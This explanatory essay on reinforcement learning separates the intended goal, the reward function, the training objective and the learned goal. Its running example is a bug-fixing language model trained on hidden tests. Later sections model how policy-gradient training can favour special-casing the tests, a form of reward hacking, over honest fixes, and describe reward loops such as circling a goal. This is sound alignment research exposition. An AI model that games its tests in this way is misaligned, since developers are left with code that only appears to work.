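# Rewards specify outcomes, not strategies: the gap between designing a reward and designing an objective

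## Four things called the objective of an AI system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system attempts a task and receives a numerical score for each attempt. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Because the system doesn't need correct answers to copy, the method suits tasks that few people, if any, know how to do well but that people can still score. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* gives master-level chess and the control of a national power grid as examples.

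Researchers use an AI system's "objective" or "goal" to mean at least four things: what the developer wants, the rule that assigns rewards, the quantity the learning algorithm increases, and whatever the finished system steers toward. These often differ, and a statement that is true of one may be false of another.

### A coding model and its hidden tests

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model to fix bugs. Each training task consists of some code, a description of a bug, and tests that the model cannot see. The model reads the description, writes out some reasoning, edits the code and submits its fix. A program then runs the hidden tests and scores the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

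The *policy* is the model seen as a rule for acting, which gives a probability to every available action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the description of the fault to the submitted fix. It includes everything the model writes, including the *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning before the answer.

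The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to a rollout, and the *verifier* (or grader) is the program, model or person that computes that number. Here the verifier is a short test script. The coding model gets an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result. The same fix gets the same number even if the chain of thought before it is gibberish.

The last piece of vocabulary is *expected return*. The return of an attempt is the sum of all the rewards along the way:

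$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

For the coding model, every term except the last is zero, so the return is either 0 or 1. The policy picks its tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The expected return is the average over all the attempts it might make. Here that average equals the probability of passing, so a model that passes a task on about 30 attempts in 100 has an expected return of about 0.3 on that task. The same concepts apply beyond language models. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses one notation of states, actions, rewards and policies for robots and drones, and extends it to "verifier-based objectives" in later chapters.

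### Where each of the four can be found

| Sense of "objective" | What fixes it | Where to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | The developer's wishes | A mind, and any documents that record its contents |
| Reward function | Whoever writes the verifier, or the data behind a learned one | A file of code or of model weights |
| Training objective | The reward function, the choice of tasks and the way the algorithm adds rewards up | A formula |
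| Learned goal | The rewards given in training, and how the network generalizes from them | Only the system's behaviour and its internals |

The *intended goal* for the coding model is working software, with the fault fixed, nothing else broken, and code that a colleague can maintain. Probably nobody wrote all of that down, and a developer may well discover part of it only after seeing a fix that passes every test but is still awful.

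The *reward function* is easier to pin down, at least when it is a program, because anyone who has the file can run it on a new submission and see the result. It is harder to pin down when people do the scoring. Suppose that programmers look at each fix and merge the ones they find useful, and that a merge counts as 1. If they never saw a fix that works but opens a security hole, no file records whether they would have merged it. In either case, the reward function is not part of the model. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it at will.

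The *training objective* is the quantity that the learning algorithm pushes up. For the coding model it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $x$ for a task drawn from the training set $D$, $y$ for a rollout that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces on that task, and $R$ for the reward. In words: the average pass rate over the training tasks. The reward function is one ingredient of this formula and the collection of tasks is another. A developer who swaps hard tasks for easy ones changes the training objective without touching a line of the verifier.

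An exercise in Sutton and Barto's book shows how much a reward function and a training objective can differ. A robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and zero at every other moment, and its designer sets it to maximize expected total reward. The robot doesn't improve, because an escape after ten steps and an escape after five hundred both add up to exactly 1, so maximizing the total doesn't favour speed. Adding discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay, changes the best policy without changing the reward function. With a factor of 0.99, the ten-step escape is worth about 0.91 and the five-hundred-step escape less than 0.01.

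Nobody writes the *learned goal*. *Outer vs inner misalignment* attributes a policy's behavior in a new situation to the rewards it received during training and how it generalizes from them. Researchers call the influences on that generalization "inductive biases", roughly the tendencies of the network and the learning algorithm to favor some solutions over others. The reward that the policy would have received in the new situation has no effect on its behavior, even if the verifier would have judged the case perfectly, because the policy was not trained there.

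Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini used three categories in the first post on the safety blog that *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* announced. Analytics India Magazine reports that they distinguished the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification that the builders actually use, and the specification that the system's behaviour reveals. The scheme is a good one, but its design specification covers both the reward function and the training objective, and the maze example is a reason to separate them.

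### The trouble with the word "goal"

Much of the confusion comes from the field's vocabulary. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that the same literature has long used "goal" for concrete accomplishments too, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. A robot can get to the refrigerator without representing a sum of rewards.

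Researchers disagree somewhat about how seriously to take the hypothesis. In their own lecture slides, Sutton and Barto consider whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later survey, holds that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", which is about right.

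*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the question precise for the case where a designer has a purpose in mind and a separate agent does the learning. The designer watches a stream of observations and prefers some policies to others because of the histories they tend to produce. The hypothesis is then that there is a reward function and a discounting rule such that the designer prefers policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ exactly when $\pi_1$ has the higher expected total reward from some point in time onward. This ties the reward function to the intended goal, but not to the learned goal. A reward that ranks policies exactly as the designer would still ranks them by the histories they produce, and does not specify what goes on inside the policy that training finds.

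Sutton and Barto's informal description of the agent as always learning to maximize its reward obscures this gap. It fairly describes the direction in which the algorithm changes the agent. But if it means that the trained system pursues reward, it is a substantive claim, which Alex Turner denies in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

### What attributing a goal commits one to

To say that a trained system has a goal is to make a falsifiable prediction about what it will do when that goal and a rival goal call for different actions. The claim needn't imply that the system is conscious or wants anything in the human sense.

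An agent's behaviour during training usually doesn't show which goal it has learned. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalises this problem by defining a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function that fits what the trained agent does in the situations it visited in training. The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin at the end of each level. Because the coin is always at the end during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both in the set. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

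Many more goals can also fit a system's behaviour than the two that come to mind. Sutton and Barto note that one policy can be optimal for many different reward signals. Their example is a signal that gives the same reward whatever happens. Every policy maximizes this signal, so it can't be used to predict what a system will do. Since some goal always fits a system's behaviour, finding one that fits shows very little.

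For the coding model, two candidate objectives are "make the software work" and "make the tests pass". On most training tasks the same fix does both. To tell them apart, an experimenter could build a task in which one test is plainly wrong, so that a correct program must fail it, and give the model enough information to notice. A model that steers toward working software would probably leave the bad test failing, perhaps with a note about it, while one that steers toward passing tests would probably change the program to pass it. A single task would be weak evidence, because the model may have misread the description, so the experimenter would want many versions with different surface details.

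Obstacles can also help show whether a system is steering toward a result, because a system that is will find another route when the usual one is blocked. Suppose the coding model has only learned to add a check for missing values whenever a program crashes. This habit raises the pass rate on many tasks, but if a crash has another cause, the model adds the same useless check again. In that case, saying that the model has a goal adds nothing to a description of the habit.

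Such tests need not reveal exactly one goal. The coding model might steer toward passing tests when its instructions mention tests, and toward pleasing the user when they don't. Or it might have only a set of habits that look purposeful on familiar tasks but not on others. "The learned goal" is a convenient label for whatever the tests reveal, which may sometimes be several goals tied to particular contexts, or nothing that should be called a goal.

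### What to achieve, not how

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise people writing a reward function to specify "what we want to achieve, not how". A chess-playing agent, for example, should get reward for winning the game, not for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Those are usually good ways to win, but an agent rewarded for them may find a way to collect the reward while losing.

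For example, suppose an agent gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the designer adds 0.2 for every piece it captures. A quick win with two captures gives a total reward of 1.4. A long game in which the agent captures thirteen pieces and is then checkmated gives −1 + 2.6, or 1.6, so the agent gets more reward for losing the long game than for winning the quick one.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reports that hand-written rewards have mixed means with ends in many recorded cases, with unintended results. In one, an agent that was supposed to reach a goal learned to circle it at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without ever finishing. The paper finds a similar danger in rewards that a model learns from data. If the learned reward in effect scores how promising the agent's situation is, the agent gets the most reward by repeatedly returning to a promising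 situation and never using it to reach the goal.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to put their knowledge of good play somewhere other than the reward, for instance in the policy that the agent starts with. The coding model's starting policy is a language model already trained on a great deal of human programming, so most of the "how" is in place before the first reward.

Still, the rule has exceptions, including one in the textbook. Researchers trained a simulated glider to gain height in turbulent air. They first followed the rule, rewarding the glider at the end of each flight for the altitude it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. It failed to learn over flights of realistic length. A reward at every step for the speed and acceleration of the rising air around the glider worked best, even though rising air is only a means to altitude. Sutton and Barto also report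 experiments in which an agent with limited time or information came closer to what its designer wanted when its reward expressed a different goal. They compare this with taste: animals cannot measure nutrition directly, so evolution gave them a reward for certain flavours, which mostly leads them to nutritious food. Designers therefore sometimes make the reward function differ from the intended goal on purpose.

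The developer of the coding model has followed the orthodox rule by giving the model a reward of 1 for passing the tests and nothing for the method it uses. Most people would say this developer has set the model's objective. Which of the four things called an objective does a developer design by writing a reward?

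## What an outcome reward states and what it leaves open

A developer who writes a verifier has at least designed a reward function. For the coding model it is a very short one. Let $f(y)$ be the final result of rollout $y$, here the submitted code. Then

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier accepts } f(y) \text{ for task } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward in this formula depends on the rollout only through its result. If two rollouts on the same task end in the same code, so that $f(y) = f(y')$, then $R(x, y) = R(x, y')$, whatever the model wrote or did along the way.

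Suppose three rollouts submit an identical fix, so each gets a reward of 1. In one, the model traces the crash to a missing value and repairs the cause. In another, it changes lines more or less at random until the error message goes away. In the third, it reproduces a patch from its earlier training on public code.

An outcome reward ranks strategies only by how often they succeed on the training tasks. If tracing the cause of a bug produces a passing fix on 60 attempts in 100 and random editing produces one on 20, a policy that traces has an expected return of 0.6 and a policy that edits at random has 0.2.

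### What stays open when the verifier is perfect

If a verifier accepts a fix exactly when the software works, the reward still doesn't specify how the model should reach that fix. The model may read files it doesn't need, or take an hour over a one-minute repair. The same submitted code gets the same reward whether the model chose an edit because it helps the user, because it expected a grader to accept it, or out of habit. The reward also doesn't specify how the model should behave where nobody computes a reward, for example when a user asks the finished model whether a product is ready to ship.

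Training can also reduce features that the reward leaves open. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model in which several good features compete for limited resources while the score counts only some of them. Maximizing the score drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent there could have raised the score. In one example, the true value is $x + y$, say happiness plus beauty, subject to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximizing $x$ alone leads to about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. This lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point is $x = y = 3$, but raises it slightly, from 4, if the starting point is $x = y = 2$. Code readability could decline in this way if the coding model had a tight token limit and readable fixes took more tokens. The argument doesn't apply if readability requires no extra resources.

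A verifier that accepts wrong results is a different problem. Suppose the hidden tests don't include an empty file, and the submitted program crashes on one. The reward is then 1 for a program the developer would reject. Better tests would fix that, but no test of the submitted code can show whether the model diagnosed the original bug or found the fix by chance.

### Where the outcome ends and the strategy begins

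The distinction between outcomes and strategies can be hard to apply to particular rewards. Suppose the developer subtracts a little reward for every second that a rollout takes. The time taken is then part of the outcome being scored, even though speed sounds like a matter of how the model works. "Fixed within a minute" describes a result just as "fixed" does. Two strategies that reach the same result in the same time still get the same reward.

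Rules are harder to express in a reward. Suppose the developer wants the model never to edit the test files, and the grader compares those files before and after the rollout. A model that edits a test, learns something from the change and then restores the file gets full reward. If the grader checks the command log instead, the same model loses reward. The same written rule can therefore lead to two different reward functions, depending on what the grader checks.

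Judged by what the grader looks at, the chess player's bonus of 0.2 per captured piece is an outcome reward, because the grader can count the missing pieces on the final board. The bonus still seems to reward a strategy, and the objection to it is that the designer doesn't want captures for their own sake. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) treats chess as one of the few domains where ends and means separate cleanly, since the queen, for instance, matters only insofar as it helps the player win.

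So "what, not how" conflates what the grader evaluates with whether the designer wants that thing for its own sake. In training, the grader's input determines what counts as outcome and what counts as strategy. The reward leaves open anything that can differ between rollouts without changing that input. A process reward adds the intermediate steps to the input, so they count as part of the outcome, but it still leaves open any reasons that never appear in those steps.

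### Two rewards with the same best policy

Designers often reward progress because a reward that arrives only at the end gives an untrained agent very little to learn from. This practice is called reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some of its well-known bugs to rewards that lack a particular mathematical form.

Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a line of four positions, with a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions, forwards or backwards, earns −1, and the move into the goal earns 100, with no discounting. Riding straight to the goal from the first position earns −3 + 100 = 97. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions raises that to 106, but a move forward followed by a move back now earns 2 −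 1 = 1, and the rider can repeat that pair forever. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whom Klassen quotes, gave a bonus of this kind to the agent mentioned earlier that circled its goal without finishing. They rewarded it for driving a bicycle towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away.

The cure is to assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and to pay only for differences in potential. A move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra amount

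$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 1. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9. A forward move between positions still brings a bonus of 3, but a backward move now brings a penalty of 3, so going forward and back costs 2, just as it did before anyone added a bonus. Every complete ride from the first position gains exactly 9, because the potentials in between cancel. Adding 9 to every option can't change which is best.

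The theorem shows that, in general, a policy is optimal with the extra term if and only if it is optimal without it. The extra term lowers the long-run value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the order of the actions stays the same. As a converse, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

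The potentials do change learning. Suppose a learner's estimates all start at zero, and after trying a move it sets its estimate for that move to the reward it received plus its best estimate for the position it reached. Suppose also that it tries each move from the second position once, before it has learned anything about the other positions. With the plain reward, both estimates are −1, so it has no basis for choosing. With the potentials, the estimates are 2 for forward and −4 for back. If training stopped there, a learner with the plain reward would choose at random in the second position, while a learner with the potentials would head for the goal, although the two rewards have the same optimal policy.

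Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner can get the same effect without any extra reward if its initial estimates are taken from the potentials. In the example, initial estimates of 6 for the third position and 0 for the first give −1 + 6 = 5 for forward and −1 + 0 = −1 for back, the same gap of 6. Potential-based shaping is therefore a way to give the learner prior knowledge about the task through the reward.

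With enough training and exploration, both bicycles would learn to ride straight. But real training runs stop early, and many tasks have more than one optimal policy. For the coding model, every policy that always passes the hidden tests is optimal, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will produce.

### How much a reward can express

If the reward hypothesis is right, a designer can state any goal as a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this with a thought experiment in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Alice must convey a task to Bob, a reward-maximizing learner, through a Markov reward, which depends on the present state and action but not on earlier ones. She may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward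 can express.

A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express some tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. Suppose a robot presses a red or a blue button in each of two rooms, and Alice wants it to press different colours. If red-then-blue and blue-then-red are both optimal, then both buttons must be equally good in each room, which makes red-then-red optimal too. To rule that out, the state needs to include a memory of the first button. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that enlarging the state in this way resolves the counterexample. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus every token so far, so it already includes everything the model has written.

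Their other counterexample is a task that requires a certain action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can express this task, because policies that differ only in that state earn the same reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* rules such tasks out, since it defines goals as preferences over histories and these policies produce identical histories. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't help a developer much, because a situation that never arises in training may well arise in use.

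Tasks that no reward can express aren't rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward if one exists. In a grid with a goal and a fire, they used it to turn two very cautious policies into a reward, and a learner trained on that reward soon adopted one of them. So a designer can sometimes write a strategy into a reward, but must already know both the strategy and the environment. Some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments, but not by a single reward that works in all of them.

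*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives exact conditions. A suitable Markov reward and discount exist if and only if the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two options, if only to be indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
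- **Continuity:** given a good, a middling and a bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that experience.

Some ordinary goals break these axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest income that keeps its average safety score at zero or above. Plan A earns 1 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 2 with a score of −1, so the company prefers A. If each plan is mixed half and half with plan C, which earns nothing and scores +1, both mixtures meet the safety limit. The mixture with B earns 1 and the mixture with A earns 0.5, so the company now prefers the one with B. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can reproduce the company's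 ranking, even if the reward can depend on the full history.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to goals whose parts the designer can't compare on one scale, which the reward hypothesis also excludes. Using several reward numbers instead of one helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be picked out by some reward of this kind.

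These results concern which behaviour a reward ranks highest. Abel and colleagues set aside how reward shapes learning, and left for later work whether reward can induce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

### Paying for the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how badly a small reward for a useful step can turn out. Its example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$. A successful attempt takes it to the instrumental goal, where each step gives a reward of $-1$. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns it to the common state.

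With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. Suppose the designer changes the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to +1 because that goal leads to the terminal one. The agent that moves on would then earn 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but an agent that stays at the instrumental goal would earn 1 on every step. Staying is now optimal, even though it earns −1 per step under the original reward, the worst possible result.

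The paper describes the designer's mistake as blending reward with value, the reward expected later from a given state. With the numbers above, a blend of 93% reward and 7% value is enough to make staying optimal. The paper proves that any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

Using value as a potential does not cause this harm, and Klassen recommends using an estimate of value this way. Without discounting, the agent then gains reward when it enters a promising state, loses the same amount if it goes back, and gets nothing extra for staying put. In the three-state example, by contrast, the agent collects the extra reward again on every step that it stays.

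Rewards learned from human choices can contain the same mistake. People who compare two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but a common method assumes that their choice depends only on the reward within each clip. In the paper's idealized case, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Something like this seems to have happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

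The theorem covers only the three-state example. According to the paper, similar trouble is likely where the states with high reward are hard to revisit and the agent can easily stay in promising states with low reward. Whether the coding model would be at risk depends on how its developer rewards partial progress. If it got 0.1 each time a failing test began to pass, it could collect more reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. It would gain nothing by doing this if it instead got 0.1 for each test that passes when it submits its fix.

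## How an outcome reward changes a language model

The verifier gives each rollout a single number as its reward. Training adjusts the coding model's parameters (the $\theta$ of the training objective) to raise the average reward. For language models, the usual method is a policy gradient, which makes sampled actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

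### From a score to a change in the weights

Take a single task $x$. The expected reward is a sum over every rollout the model might produce:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

A small change to $\theta$ alters the probabilities but leaves the rewards alone, because the test script doesn't depend on $\theta$. The gradient, which is the direction of change that raises $J$ fastest, is therefore

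$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, since there are astronomically many possible rollouts. But calculus gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting that turns the sum into an average over the rollouts that the model itself produces:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

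A handful of attempts is enough to estimate an average. For each attempt, the algorithm finds the change to $\theta$ that would make that attempt more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and adds up the results. The verifier can be any program, because the algorithm uses only the number it returns. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that this signal depends on whether an attempt is correct, not on how the model spreads its probability among the correct ones.

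A language model writes a rollout token by token, so the log-probability of the whole is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reward for the whole rollout thus multiplies the update for every token in it.

In practice the algorithm first subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward, and the difference $R - b$ is called the *advantage*. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all rollouts always sum to 1 and so the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is zero. But it can make estimates from a few attempts much less noisy. With rewards of 1 and 0, a failed attempt has no effect if there is no baseline, but if the baseline is the average reward, the update makes that attempt less likely.

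### Grading attempts against one another

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same task. DeepSeek introduced it for its DeepSeekMath model, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts, to avoid the cost of training a separate network to predict rewards. The model makes $G$ attempts, and attempt $i$ gets the advantage

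$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the coding model makes 8 attempts to fix a bug and 2 of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failing one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$.

Every token of a passing attempt gets the +1.73, including the tokens of a pointless detour through the wrong file. When an attempt contains a correct diagnosis but fails because of a mistyped variable name, each token of the diagnosis still gets −0.58. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes this as a lack of step-level credit assignment and warns that it can reinforce shortcuts that keep accuracy up without improving the reasoning.

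Some of these errors cancel over many attempts. If all 8 attempts open with the same remark, the pushes on it add up to $2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$, or about zero. But if a useless step happens to occur in both passing attempts and only three of the failing ones, the sum is about +1.73, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. On other tasks, the same step may occur more often in failures, which would make the model less likely to repeat it. The increases don't cancel for a step that reliably accompanies success, whether or not it contributes to it.

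*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of producing larger advantages on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If only 1 of the 8 attempts had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, compared with +1 for each passing attempt if 4 had passed.

An outcome reward can only reinforce what a model already sometimes does. If all the attempts at a task get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Agrawal and colleagues give the probability of that as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt passes and $G$ is the number of attempts. With 8 attempts, it is about 10% for $p = 0.25$ and 92% for $p = 0.01$. They found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition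 problems, and on 82.9% of those in a harder set. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

The standard form of GRPO, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, also limits how much the policy changes, using clipping and a KL penalty. When the algorithm takes several steps on the same batch of attempts, clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favours. The KL penalty subtracts from the objective a measure of how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the model before this training.

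### Two strategies that pass the same tests

These updates are too complicated to follow through thousands of tokens, so it helps to study a smaller problem. In July 2026 Geodesic, a non-profit AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, published several toy models in which an AI system picks one of three options and is trained with an ordinary policy gradient.

Suppose the coding model has three ways to handle a bug. It can make an honest fix. It can special-case the tests, which means guessing the inputs they are likely to use and writing code that returns the right answer for those inputs only. Or it can flounder and fail. Each strategy $i$ has an adjustable score $z_i$, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

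$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The expected reward is $\bar R = \sum_j p_j r_j$, where $r_j$ is the average reward of strategy $j$. Raising $z_i$ raises $p_i$ at the expense of the others. In symbols, the derivative of $p_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i(1 - p_i)$ if $j = i$ and $-p_i p_j$ otherwise. Putting this into $\bar R$ gives the expected change to each score:

$$\Delta z_i \propto p_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

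The term in brackets is the strategy's advantage, and $p_i$ is how often the model uses that strategy. Training therefore reinforces a good strategy only slightly if the model rarely uses it.

Let the honest fix start at 0.3, special-casing at 0.1 and failure at 0.6, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.4, so the changes are

- honest fix: $0.3 \times (1 - 0.4) = +0.18$
- special-casing: $0.1 \times (1 - 0.4) = +0.06$
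- failure: $0.6 \times (0 - 0.4) = -0.24$

After one step of size 1, the ratio of honest fixes to special-casing rises from 3.0 to $3.0 \times e^{0.18 - 0.06}$, or about 3.38, even though both earn the same reward. Both strategies become more common, with the honest fix at about 38% and special-casing at about 11%. If special-casing had started at 0.3 and the honest fix at 0.1, the step would have increased special-casing's lead instead.

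The gap never stops growing. Let $d = z_{\text{honest}} - z_{\text{special}}$, which is the logarithm of the ratio. Since both strategies earn 1, $d$ changes at the rate

$$\dot d = (p_{\text{honest}} - p_{\text{special}})(1 - \bar R)$$

The second factor is positive whenever the model has some chance of failing, which it always has because a softmax never makes a probability exactly zero. The first factor is positive exactly when $d$ is positive. So if $d$ starts above zero, it rises, stays positive and keeps rising. This is essentially Geodesic's proof. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) contains the earliest proof that Geodesic knows of. Both proofs assume a fixed list of strategies with fixed average rewards, one independent score per strategy, exact gradients, a tie for the highest reward, and at least one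 strategy that earns less.

With very small steps, the example follows this path:

| Pass rate | Honest fix | Special-casing | Failure | Honest to special-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 66% | 54% | 12% | 34% | 4.3 |
| 89% | 79% | 10% | 11% | 7.7 |
| 97% | 91% | 6% | 3% | 14.3 |

Special-casing gains a little while there are plenty of failures to displace. Then it declines, even though it passes the tests every single time.

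Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the less likely of two tied strategies eventually disappears. In this example it does. The changes to the three scores always sum to zero, and the score for failure falls without limit, so the sum of the other two scores must rise without limit. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the difference $e^{-z_{\text{special}}} - e^{-z_{\text{honest}}}$ stays constant when two strategies earn the same reward. If the scores start as the logarithms of the probabilities, that constant is about 6.7, which keeps the score for special-casing below about −1.9. The score for the honest fix must therefore rise without limit, and the probability of special-casing falls toward zero. This happens slowly, because the updates shrink as failures become rare.

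### When the shortcut pays better

A tie in reward between the honest route and a hack is a special case. Perhaps more often, the honest route is harder. Geodesic considers a model that can solve only 80% of its tasks faithfully but has a hack that always works, so its average reward is 0.8 if it works faithfully and 1 if it uses the hack.

With the same starting probabilities, the mean reward is now $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.34$. The honest fix gains $0.3 \times 0.46 = +0.138$ and special-casing gains $0.1 \times 0.66 = +0.066$. The honest fix still gains more at first because the model tries it three times as often, which outweighs its smaller advantage.

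The honest fix loses its lead as training continues. Suppose the model now produces 90% honest fixes, 8% special-casing and 2% failures. The mean reward is then $0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80$, the same as the reward for an honest fix, so the honest fix has zero advantage, while special-casing still gains $0.08 \times 0.2 = +0.016$. Turning the remaining failures into successes could raise the mean reward only to 0.82, and any further rise requires special-casing to displace honest fixes. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under exact gradients, from any starting point, the probability of every strategy below the highest average reward eventually goes to zero.

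In a model like this, the strategy the finished system uses can depend on when the developer stops training. A developer would probably be pleased with the 90-8-2 model. Geodesic suggests that readers try this in its simulator by starting with the hack at a disadvantage, watching the policy learn the faithful solution, and then adding more steps, which makes the paths veer sharply towards the hack.

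Starting with a model that favours honest fixes delays the shortcut, and a long enough delay may be enough for a developer. The model might also get better at honest fixes during training until they succeed every time. They would then earn as much reward as the shortcut while the model still chose them far more often. The toy model doesn't include this possibility because its rewards are fixed.

### Luck in small samples

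The calculations so far use the exact gradient, which assumes infinitely many attempts per step. A real group might contain 8 attempts. With the starting probabilities above, the chance that such a group contains no special-cased fix is $0.9^8$, or 43%. In about one group in ten, special-casing passes the tests more often than the honest fix does.

Suppose a group contains two special-cased fixes, no honest ones and six failures. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75, so the score for special-casing rises by $\tfrac{2}{8} \times 0.75 \approx 0.19$. The score for the honest fix gets no update. After one step, the ratio of honest to special-cased fixes falls from 3.0 to about 2.5, whereas the exact gradient would have raised it to 3.38. The next group is sampled from the updated policy, which special-cases slightly more often, so an early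 chance result like this one makes similar results more likely.

Geodesic ran many simulations from a starting point at which two equally rewarded options were equally likely. A policy that starts there stays balanced under the exact gradient, but some simulated runs drifted towards one option and some towards the other. The runs spread further apart with small groups and a high learning rate. When the rewards were 0.8 and 1, some starting points that led to the faithful solution under the exact gradient led to the hack in a fraction of the sampled runs.

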